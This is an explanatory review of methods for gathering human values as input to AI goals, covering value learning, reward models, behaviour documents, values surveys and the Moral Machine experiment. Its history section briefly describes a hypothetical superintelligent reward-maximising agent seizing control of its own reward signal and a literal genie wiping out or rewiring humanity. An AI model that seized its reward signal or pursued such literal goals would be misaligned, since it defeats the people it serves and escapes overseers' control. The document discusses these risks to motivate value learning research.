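# Collecting Human Values at Scale as Input to AI Goals: Surveys, Scenarios, Interviews and Their Limits

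## What collecting human values for an AI's goals involves

Collecting human values for AI means trying to find out what large numbers of people care about and to turn the findings into goals or rules of conduct that developers can build into an AI system. The work draws on survey research, moral psychology, economics, voting theory and machine learning. Researchers ask people questions, describe situations for them to judge, interview them at length, or study choices they have already made. The second, less familiar half of the job is to combine thousands of conflicting answers and write the result in a form that a machine can learn from.

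A system that pursues goals needs those goals in some form, and nobody can write down everything that people care about. People can usually leave much of this unsaid with each other. A hospital manager who asks a colleague to shorten the waiting list does not need to add that he mustn't strike off the sickest patients, because the colleague already knows that. But nothing stops a program built to minimise the number of names on the list from removing those patients unless somebody has designed it not to. Today's language models have learned much of this background from human text, but training can give a model the information that people object to something without giving it any tendency to avoid that thing.

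Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described coding values directly into an artificial agent as very challenging, with a constant risk that mistakes would have strongly negative consequences. This difficulty motivates the suggestion, which he traces to work from 2011 and 2012, that an agent should learn its values during development, much as children do. The material it learns from has to come from people.

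### Values, preferences and ways of finding them out

A value is something a person considers important and uses to judge outcomes or conduct, such as fairness or honesty. A preference is narrower because it ranks one option above another for a given person in a given situation. For example, a patient may prefer a blunt doctor to a soothing one because she values honesty, or because she is impatient. Another patient who values honesty just as much may still prefer the soothing doctor because she trusts him more. So one cannot simply infer people's values from their preferences, or their preferences from their values.

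The difference matters for AI because preferences depend on the options people have in view. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make this point in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and borrow a tighter definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are the criteria people use in choosing, except the merely instrumental ones. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may want a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes. They add that values can be used to build an AI's goals only if people can understand them, they are clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and there is some way to reconcile one person's with another's. Single words such as "freedom" are not clear enough to judge a model by, since almost any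 answer to a hard question can be described as respecting freedom.

Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to disclose their values or preferences. A stated preference is what a person says he prefers, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from his actions. The two often differ. Someone may say he wants to spend his evenings reading history and then watch football every night. Relying on his behaviour has its own problem, which *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of what 22 AI safety authors had written about human values by early 2019, reports from Armstrong's work. If R is the reward, meaning what the person wants, and p is the planner, meaning the way he turns wants into actions, then an observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. A competent planner who loves football watches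 football every night, and so does a weak-willed one who loves history. More observation can't distinguish them without an added assumption about which parts of a person's behaviour express what he wants. Armstrong suggested using regret, so that if the man is sorry every morning, that counts as evidence that he wants to read history.

Aggregation is a rule that turns many people's answers into one result, such as a majority vote. A specification is a statement of what an AI system should pursue or how it should behave. It must be precise enough to train or test the system against, so "Be kind" is too vague to qualify.

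### Three forms a goal can take

What researchers need to collect depends on how the AI system will use the answers. The oldest proposal, at least in theoretical writing, is to build a utility function, which assigns a number u(o) to every outcome o. The system then picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from preferences. If a person can say which of any two options she prefers, or that she is indifferent, and if her rankings, including those of gambles, meet a few consistency conditions, then a utility function exists that reproduces them.

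This requires an enormous amount of human data. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs to compare, and a system acting in the world can bring about vastly more outcomes than that, many of which nobody has imagined. People also break the consistency conditions, for instance by reversing a choice when someone describes the same options in different words.

Training a reward model requires much less. A reward model gives an AI's outputs a numerical score, and it is trained on human judgements, usually comparisons in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the usual method, called Bradley-Terry, training adjusts the scores r so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. A second round of training then makes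 the language model more likely to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The raters in this arrangement rank pieces of text rather than states of the world, and they never explain their choices, so their values show only in the pattern of their rankings. Klingefjord and colleagues object that in practice the raters are a small set of paid contractors following instructions from an even smaller set of employees, and that it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected the finished model.

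The third form is a behaviour document, a specification in ordinary language such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* explains that Anthropic prefers prose about values to a rulebook because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions synthetic data and the ranking of responses as further uses. The forms therefore overlap, since developers can use a document to generate comparisons that would otherwise have come from raters.

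A behaviour document doesn't strictly need human data, since a handful of employees can write one. Survey answers and public comments serve as advice on what it should say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a capable model could not work out good conduct from an instruction to be helpful and safe, because what counts as helpful and safe is a value judgement on which people differ: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". That seems right, and it is the best short argument for collecting values even when the model is capable. The word "goal" needs care, though, because OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants its models to pursue on their own initiative; the models should follow a ranked set of instructions. A utility function specifies which outcomes to bring about, whereas most of the Model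 Spec is about how to behave, which is a narrower and perhaps easier thing to ask people about.

### From a question to a trained system

Whatever its form, the material passes through the same sequence: a question, individual answers, a combined result, a specification and a trained system. Suppose developers are deciding how a medical assistant built on a language model should handle bad news. They ask people whether the assistant should volunteer a poor prognosis that the patient has not asked about. A broader question, such as "Should the AI be honest?", would not help them decide because nearly everyone would say yes.

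Of a thousand people who reply, 550 say yes and 450 say no. Some were thinking of a frightened parent, others of themselves, and some would answer differently next week. These errors are in the individual answers before anyone adds them up.

A rule then has to combine the replies. Majority voting gives "yes". A rule that looks for an answer both sides could accept might give "ask the patient how much he wants to know", which nobody chose because it was not on the form. The replies limit the possible results, but the result also depends on which rule is chosen.

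Somebody must then write the specification, and the thousand replies don't cover most of what it must contain, such as what counts as a poor prognosis, what to do when the patient is sixteen, and what to do when the test is unreliable. The drafters fill these gaps with their own judgement. The last step is training, and the trained system may not do what the specification requires. OpenAI lists several reasons for this in its own models. Training can lag behind changes to the document or teach something that conflicts with it, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in a new situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published by OpenAI, presents a set of tests of how well the company's models follow its Model Spec. Such tests are possible only because the document is specific enough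 to determine when a model has failed to follow it.

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the same process into three parts: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into an "alignment target", and training a model on that target. Their own method, Moral Graph Elicitation, covers the first two and leaves training for later work. They define an alignment target as a data structure that can be turned into a training objective. The definition is usefully demanding, because much public consultation about AI doesn't meet it. A table showing that 55 per cent of respondents favour disclosure combines people's answers, but no one can train a model on it. However, their scheme puts both combining answers and writing a specification under "reconciling". The medical case suggests keeping these separate, because a fair vote can still lead to a badly drafted rule, and careful drafting won't fix a vote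 on the wrong question. Armstrong proposed another three-part scheme in 2019, which Turchin and Denkenberger summarise as identifying preferences, synthesising a utility function from them, and checking that the function is not terribly wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues' scheme has no equivalent of that final check.

### Where the idea came from

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) named and first formally stated the proposal that a machine should learn what to value instead of receiving a finished list. The paper argues against using reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to maximise a reward signal, for machines far more intelligent than people. Such an agent's only goal is more reward, which will diverge from human goals because those are about other things. An agent intelligent enough to seize control of the signal could maximise its reward without doing anything useful for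 people.

Dewey's alternative, the value learner, starts out uncertain about its utility function. It assigns a probability to each of many possible functions based on the evidence so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over all the functions and weighted by their probabilities. As people supply more evidence about what they want, the probabilities shift towards the functions that fit. LessWrong's *Value Learning* dates most earlier proposals for bringing human values into AI to about 2004 to 2010. One of these was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly the idea of acting on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

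Dewey states in his abstract that the scheme requires the designers to tell the agent what counts as evidence about the unknown function. Most of the difficulty now lies in this step. The designers must decide, for example, whether a survey reply, a purchase, or a remark made in anger is evidence of what someone values. The formula works equally well whatever they decide, so it doesn't help them choose.

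A year later, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that people's own accounts of themselves, the most obvious source of evidence about their values, are a poor one. They begin by imagining an all-powerful, perfectly literal genie that will return in fifty years to receive a moral code, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds repeating one blissful moment. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If asked to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people until they desire only to lie on the ground. The assumption of perfect literalness is somewhat dated, since language models now interpret ordinary instructions fairly well, and companies that write behaviour documents depend on this. But the examples still support the narrower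 point that none of these short formulas captures what people care about.

Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence from psychology bears more directly on surveys. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenters then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they had swapped it, by sleight of hand, for the rejected one. Very few of the men noticed. The others explained a choice they had not made, and some said they liked the woman's smile when the woman they had actually chosen was solemn. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong.

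The swapped photographs show only that people invent reasons for a trivial choice between strangers. Someone who fails that test may still know that they want their children to be safe. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread or a feeling of cleanliness changed moral judgements. These results call for some caution because, as Turchin and Denkenberger note, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay have warned that psychology's reproducibility crisis makes it hard to identify the correct theory of human values. The remaining evidence still makes values harder to collect, since a person's explanation of an answer is weaker evidence than the answer itself, and neither measures a value directly.

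Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that no proposal for value learning had satisfactorily defined human values, and it is hard to build a machine to learn something undefined. He found the closest formal concept, a utility function built from preferences, inadequate because it records what someone chooses but not why. It does not properly represent an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it, or the difference between craving a thing and enjoying it, and it does not explain how values change. It also cannot extend old values to new circumstances. For example, American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, presumably because the change did landowners little harm and made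 air travel possible. A survey taken before the invention would have recorded firm support for ownership "indefinitely upwards", and a machine with only that answer could not have inferred that the reasons behind it no longer applied.

Sotala suggested that values are concepts covering situations in which a person has previously been rewarded, so that the person comes to care about those situations for their own sake. He called this idea preliminary, and there are many other theories. Those that Turchin and Denkenberger collected contradict one another, and the deepest split is over whether values exist in the head before anyone asks about them or appear only in behaviour such as choice or approval. A survey can measure values that already exist, accurately or not, but if values appear only in behaviour, the way the questions are asked partly determines the results.

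Most technical research has proceeded without settling the matter. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of "value alignment" varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (August 2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and judged that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, while 90 per cent treated them as measurable and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. They also found that 91 per cent did not specify whose values were at issue, and only 29 papers gave the number of people who had done the rating. One exception was the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which acknowledged that it had aligned the model to the stated preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to "human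 values" in any broader sense.

These percentages should be read with caution. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers of 2016 to 2024 that cite four well-known works on training assistants and learning from human feedback, so their selection method partly explains the heavy reliance on preferences. The sample also ends before the behaviour documents of 2026. They report agreement of around 85 per cent between annotators, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70. Annotators agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, and 75 per cent of the time on whether it defines them, which is the finding more likely to be quoted. A standard correction for chance agreement reduces that second figure to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

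## Asking people directly: surveys of values

Suppose again that developers ask a thousand people whether a medical assistant should volunteer a poor prognosis, and 550 say yes. What the developers can infer about everyone else depends on who those thousand people are and how they came to take the survey.

### From a sample to a population

Survey researchers choose a population, the whole group they want to describe, such as all the adults in a country, and question a sample of it. If they pick the sample at random, giving everyone in the population an equal chance of selection, they can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure. For an evenly divided population and a sample of n people, the result is within 0.98/√n of the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. With a thousand people, that is about 3 percentage points either way.

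Random sampling is expensive because interviewers have to track down the particular people selected. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a £1 million grant to run the next British round of one survey this way. A cheaper method is to survey volunteers from an online panel until quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education are full.

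Respondents may rate each value on a scale, rank several values, or choose a few from a list. Ratings allow people to call everything very important. Ranking and choosing force them to prioritize, but don't show how much more important one value is to them than another. Someone who finds honesty slightly more important than kindness gives the same ranking as someone who finds it ten times more important.

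Samples rarely match the population, and researchers correct for this by weighting. Suppose half the population is under 50, but the developers recruited online and got 700 people under 50 and only 300 older ones. In the younger group 490 people (70 per cent) said yes, and in the older group 60 (20 per cent) did, for a total of 550 out of 1,000, or 55 per cent. Researchers give each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.7, or 0.714, for the younger group and 0.5/0.3, or 1.667, for the older. The weighted count of yes votes is 490 × 0.714 + 60 × 1.667, or about 450, so support falls to 45 per cent and the majority is now against.

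Weighting the replies this way increases the margin of error, because the thousand replies now carry only as much information as about 840 equally weighted ones. It also assumes that the 300 older people who answered think like the older people who didn't, which can't be checked from the sample. If older people who join online panels are keener on medical technology than those who don't, giving them more weight makes the error worse. Weighting also can't correct for a group in which nobody answered.

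### Schwartz's ten values

Developers can't use answers about one medical assistant to decide how a tutor or a financial adviser should behave. Psychologists, however, have tried to measure values that people carry from one situation to another. The best-known scheme is by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives values from three things people must do to survive: meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups going. Since everyone has these needs, he expects people everywhere to recognise the values.

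Schwartz's original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence means care for the people one is in regular contact with, and universalism means concern for all people and for nature. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite ones conflict, as power does with universalism. He treats the circle as continuous, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful, and a later version of the theory has nineteen.

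His first questionnaire lists 57 abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents pick the most and least important, then rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This format assumes people have put their values into abstract words and can report them. The later portrait questionnaires assume less. They describe a person in a line or two, for example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents mark how much that person is like them.

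The European Social Survey uses a 21-item portrait version that nine in ten people finish within five minutes, but short forms are less reliable. A statistic called alpha measures how closely people's answers to items meant to capture the same value go together, with a maximum of 1. Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.57 for the 21-item form and 0.77 for the newest one, which has 57 items. An average of 0.57 is tolerable for comparing large groups but poor for describing any one person.

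Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average questionnaire ratings of values in samples from 13 nations, then in about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and 19,000 students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the order of values correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall order.

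This is the most encouraging result in the field for anyone hoping to build one AI for everybody, but the samples were less broad than the list of nations suggests. Among the 13, the Chinese sample consisted of Shanghai factory workers, the South African sample of employed white people in Midrand, and the Dutch sample of employed men. The teachers and students make it less likely that the choice of samples produced the pattern, although both groups have had more schooling than most people. Schwartz and Bardi also considered whether the ratings were only lip service. They cite studies from some twenty countries that link the ratings to behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation, which makes pure lip service unlikely.

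### The World Values Survey

Schwartz asks about values in general, whereas much of the World Values Survey asks about specific issues, such as whether divorce is justifiable or whether children should learn obedience. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the survey in 1981. According to the Center for Political Studies, in *World Values Survey (WVS)*, it has since covered more than 120 countries, and its eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026. The questionnaire for that wave has over 200 questions, according to *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, an account of the South African survey.

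The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, mostly from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, held at GESIS, a German social science archive, combines it with the European Values Study for a total of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues' *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set* describes national samples of adults living in private households, whom interviewers mostly questioned face to face. The target was an effective sample of 1,200 in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million people, and at least 1,500 in very large ones such as China. A plain average over all respondents would therefore give a resident of the Maldives far more weight than a resident of China. An AI's developers would have to decide on moral grounds whether to weight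 each country equally or in proportion to its population.

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) examined whether values are converging across the 76 countries with more than one survey wave. They put answers to the 40 value questions common to every wave on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of country averages. The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141 per cent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience in children, though most of the increase came in the first five waves, after which the spread levelled off. Countries in the same region became more alike.

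Australia and Pakistan illustrate the pattern. When the survey first reached each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, the share has fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Their scores on divorce were already far apart, at 0.45 for Australia and 0.10 for Pakistan, and are now further apart, at 0.74 and 0.15.

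The survey's organisers describe the same decades more optimistically. The World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places countries on two dimensions, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression, and reports that their positions relative to one another have been remarkably stable. It also describes humanity as a whole as being in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". Countries can stay in the same order while moving further apart, so the stability is compatible with growing divergence. The claim about humanity as a whole is harder to reconcile with Jackson and Medvedev's finding that the averages for Asia and Africa hardly moved on the seven questions that diverged most. Calling the change progress is also a moral judgement, which a survey of opinion can't establish.

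These results also make the consensus that Schwartz and Bardi found less useful to a developer. An Australian and a Pakistani may both rank benevolence first and still disagree about divorce, so "Be benevolent", like "Be kind", is too vague to serve as a specification.

### Why a 6 in one country may not be a 6 in another

People differ in how they use a rating scale. Suppose one respondent gives honesty 7 and wealth 5, and another gives them 5 and 3. The second may care less about both, or may simply avoid the top of any scale. If whole countries differ in this way, comparing their raw averages measures how people use the scale as well as what they value. The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts each person's or country's own average, so that both respondents come out at +1 for honesty and −1 for wealth. Schwartz and Bardi did this for national samples, adjusting every one to the same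 overall mean. Centring also removes any real difference in how much people care about values overall, so centred data can show which values people in each country put first, but not in which countries people feel more strongly.

Translation adds another difficulty. Schwartz has one person translate a questionnaire and another, who hasn't seen the English, translate it back. He then comments on what has shifted, usually in about half the items, and this typically takes three rounds. The World Values Survey requires a translation for every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of a country's people. For the 2023 interviews in India, that meant only Hindi, although hundreds of millions of Indians speak another language at home.

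Even when translated perfectly, a survey item can measure different things in different countries. People may agree that one should always obey the rules out of respect for others where officials are honest, but out of fear or resignation where officials take bribes. Researchers look for this problem by checking whether, in each country, the items meant to capture one value group together and stay separate from the others. By this test, Schwartz's original questionnaire kept all ten values distinct in only 30 per cent of 49 samples, and the newest version did so in 80 per cent of 90. Some failures are probably noise, because most samples had only 150 to 300 people. But Schwartz adds that the values usually separate better in richer countries, so the questionnaire may work worst for the people AI developers already know least about.

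### The Anthropic Public Record

None of these surveys was designed with AI in mind. In June 2026, Anthropic published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series entirely about AI (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It ran 52 parallel samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity, and weighted the results to match the resident population.

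Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 0.4, so the unequal weights reduce the survey's precision to that of a simple random sample of roughly 27,000 people. Much of that loss presumably comes from sampling similar numbers of people in small and large states so that each state could be reported on separately. The target was about 1,000 people in most states, but the Alaska sample had only 232.

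Respondents chose their three main hopes from a list of 17. Forty-eight per cent chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36 per cent chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and an easier life were each chosen by 23 per cent. Therapy and relief from loneliness came last.

Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted people as worried if they were at least "somewhat worried". Job loss worried the most people, at 64 per cent, and ranked first in every state and in both main parties. The only other harms that worried a majority were becoming unable to think without AI, at 56 per cent, and misinformation, at 52 per cent.

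Among people who use AI every day at work, 54 per cent worried about losing jobs, compared with 70 per cent of people who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who worry less may be more willing to use it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Fear of becoming dependent on AI had little to do with current dependence. About a fifth of those who feared it said they would feel significant disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, compared with a third of those who didn't.

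Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19 per cent, the federal government and international bodies 20 per cent each, and independent experts 43 per cent. Seventy-one per cent wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, and 44 per cent included putting safety ahead of growth. An AI company published these results even though they reflect badly on AI companies, which is some evidence of its candour. However, the company also chose the 17 hopes and 20 harms in the survey, so respondents could not select a hope it had left out.

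Poll answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last of the 20 harms, at 27 per cent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. The polls were ten months apart, with alarming news in between, so opinion may have shifted. But the gap may also reflect the difference between picking worries from a long list and answering a direct question about human survival.

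### What a designer can take from 48 per cent

Curing disease was the most popular hope, at 48 per cent. If everyone had picked three of the 17 hopes at random, each would have received about 18 per cent, so this is a clear sign that curing disease matters to many Americans. A company could reasonably use this result to decide which research to fund or which products to build first.

The figure is much less useful to someone designing a system's goals. It counts the people who chose cures but doesn't measure how much any of them values a cure. Most of the 52 per cent who chose other things would presumably welcome one too. Respondents also didn't say what they would give up for a cure. Someone who ticked "curing diseases" might not accept a system reading her medical records without asking, or testing a drug on a few people who haven't been told the risks. A designer who set u(cure) = 0.48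 and u(helping disabled people) = 0.36 would be treating popularity as importance. The system would also have no basis for deciding whether one cure for a rare disease outweighs better wheelchairs for a million people, because the survey didn't mention amounts.

The survey let respondents name only three hopes but as many fears as they liked, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable, as Anthropic itself warns. They therefore don't show that Americans fear job loss (64 per cent) more than they hope for cures (48 per cent).

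### Asking how much

Trade-off questions measure how much people value one thing relative to another, which a list of their top three hopes can't show. Health economists, for example, ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given illness. If someone answers eight, a year with the illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy year to her, provided every year counts equally. A utility function is made of such numbers, and with enough of them a system could compare a treatment that extends life with one that relieves pain.

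But these questions are hard to answer. Most people have never had to decide how many happy lives would justify one life of extreme suffering, and a figure produced on the spot may mean little. Their answer may depend on whether the happy lives already exist or somebody has to create them, and on what the suffering involves. Some people will refuse any exchange, which is hard to average with other people's numbers. If 99 people say that ten of one good outweigh one of another, and the hundredth says it takes a million, the mean is about 10,010 and the median is 10, so the result depends heavily on which one the designer uses.

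Surveys can also ask people to make a realistic decision within set limits. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues) draws on a Dutch consultation about relaxing Covid-19 restrictions, which used a method called participatory value evaluation. Participants saw policy options and their expected effects, chose the package they would recommend within the government's limits, and could explain why. One participant who wanted nursing homes to readmit visitors wrote that loneliness was a bigger killer than the virus. Choosing a package is easier than saying how much of one value you would trade for another, but it still requires people to give something up.

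The values participants reveal this way apply mainly to the decision at hand. Liscio and colleagues point out that the same person may put freedom above safety in general but safety above freedom in a pandemic. They expect lay people to find it easier to choose between preserving the landscape and energy independence than between "security" and "self-direction". They also expect decision makers to learn more from the answer. A developer gets clearer answers from such specific questions but must ask a great many of them.

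### Comparing a model with the public

Researchers can also use survey answers to test a finished model. An early example is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2023 in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave a language model multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the share of people in different countries who gave each answer. A model that assigns 95 per cent probability to one answer is a poor match for a country split 60 to 40, even if the majority chose that answer.

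By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Prompting it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, later trained models on such data to predict how a country's people would answer. The predictions were more accurate than with prompting alone, but even the best models were still inaccurate, especially on questions that were not in their training data. Such predictions are therefore a weak substitute for asking people, particularly on new questions about AI, where developers most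 need the answers.

A close match with survey responses would not settle how an assistant should behave either. A model that reproduced Pakistani opinion exactly would name obedience as an important quality in children 49 per cent of the time. That would describe Pakistan accurately, but a parent who asks for advice needs something other than an answer chosen at random in proportion to its popularity.

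### People who never answer

Every survey described here leaves out people whom AI will affect. The Anthropic Public Record covers only people who are online, but it is weighted to match all US residents aged 16 and over. Online respondents therefore represent offline people of the same age and education, though the two groups' views on AI may be quite different. Anthropic's interview study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, spans 159 countries but includes only users of Anthropic's model.

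The World Values Survey reaches people without the internet, since most of its interviewers go to their homes. But it covers only private households, so it excludes prisoners, people sleeping rough and residents of nursing homes. Leaving out nursing home residents is a serious problem for the medical assistant, because many of the people most likely to receive a poor prognosis are in institutions or too ill to fill in a form.

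Almost all surveys of values leave out children. The World Values Survey generally starts at age 18 and the Anthropic survey at 16, and Schwartz considers his portrait questionnaires suitable from age 13. Parents can answer for younger children, but a child may not want what the parent wants, such as a tutoring program that reports everything to the parent.

People not yet born can't answer surveys, though a system built to last, or one that shapes its successors, may affect more of them than of people alive today. Researchers can ask living people how much weight future people should have, but the answers are still the opinions of the living. Survey results since 1981 give little reason to assume that later generations will share those opinions. In Australia, for example, the share of people who think obedience is important in a child has fallen by more than half.

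## Choices between outcomes in moral dilemmas

A survey respondent can rate honesty and kindness as equally important, but she has to choose between them in a scenario where they conflict. Suppose a dying man asks an AI medical assistant whether he will live to see his daughter's wedding, and the truthful answer is almost certainly no. Whether the respondent wants the assistant to tell him or change the subject, she gives up some of one value for the other.

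A scenario is a described situation that a respondent judges or makes a choice about. Respondents do not have to put numbers on their values, because a researcher can estimate how much each feature of a crash mattered to them from enough choices between two pictures of crashes. However, the researcher decides what the pictures show and which answers are possible.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports its results. Visitors see two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes have failed, one in which it stays on course and one in which it swerves. The car kills a different group of characters in each, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 of these dilemmas.

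A program generates the crashes at random, within rules, using 20 characters that include a baby in a pushchair, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Each session has 13 crashes, with two for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and high status against low. The thirteenth crash is completely random. For a gender crash, the program draws a number from one to five, picks that many female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side.

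The program also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or where there are no signals. Awad and colleagues report in their supplement that these variations multiply 1,421,927 basic crashes by 18, giving about 26 million. Randomising breaks the links between attributes. If the young characters always crossed legally and the old ones never did, nobody could tell whether players were favouring youth or obedience to the law.

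By December 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages. Each person made only about 17 decisions on average, so the estimates describe players as a group and reveal little about any one of them.

### Measuring how much an attribute matters

Awad and colleagues measured the importance of an attribute by its average marginal component effect, which is the probability that players spare a group with the attribute minus the probability that they spare a group without it, averaged over everything else that varies. For age, the formula is the sum over all situations s of P(s) × [P(spared | young, s) − P(spared | old, s)], where P(s) is the weight given to each situation.

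An invented example shows how this works. Suppose 500 crashes each set young pedestrians against old ones, and only the crossing signals vary.

| Signals | Crashes | Players spared the young | Players spared the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 210 (70%) | 90 (30%) |
| Young cross on green, old on red | 100 | 85 (85%) | 15 (15%) |
| Young cross on red, old on green | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) |

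The calculation compares young and old people in the same legal position. When there were no signals, players spared the young 70 per cent of the time and the old 30 per cent, a difference of 40 points. They spared young people crossing on green 85 per cent of the time and old people crossing on green 60 per cent, a difference of 25 points. For people crossing on red, the figures were 40 and 15 per cent, also a difference of 25 points. The effect of being young is the average of these three differences, (40 + 25 + 25)/3 = 30 points, or 0.30.

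Pooling all 500 crashes would instead give 67 − 33 = 34 points, only because crashes without signals are more common in the table. The Moral Machine also showed crashes without signals more often, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this. The corrected figure still reflects the mix of situations the designers chose, which isn't the mix on real roads.

An average can also hide exceptions. The effect of 0.30 in the table favours the young, but when the young cross on red and the old cross on green, 60 per cent of players spare the old. A car programmed to spare the young because of the average would go against the majority in that case.

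### What the players chose

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Every crash that tested age set a younger group against an older one, so the effect of 0.49 for age means that players spared the younger group about three times out of four. The weakest preference, for letting the car stay on course, had an effect of 0.06, or roughly 53 per cent to 47.

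Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, though more likely than a cat, so the preference for humans over pets did not extend to every human.

To compare countries, "The Moral Machine Experiment" calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. It then grouped the countries by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, and chose three groups. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

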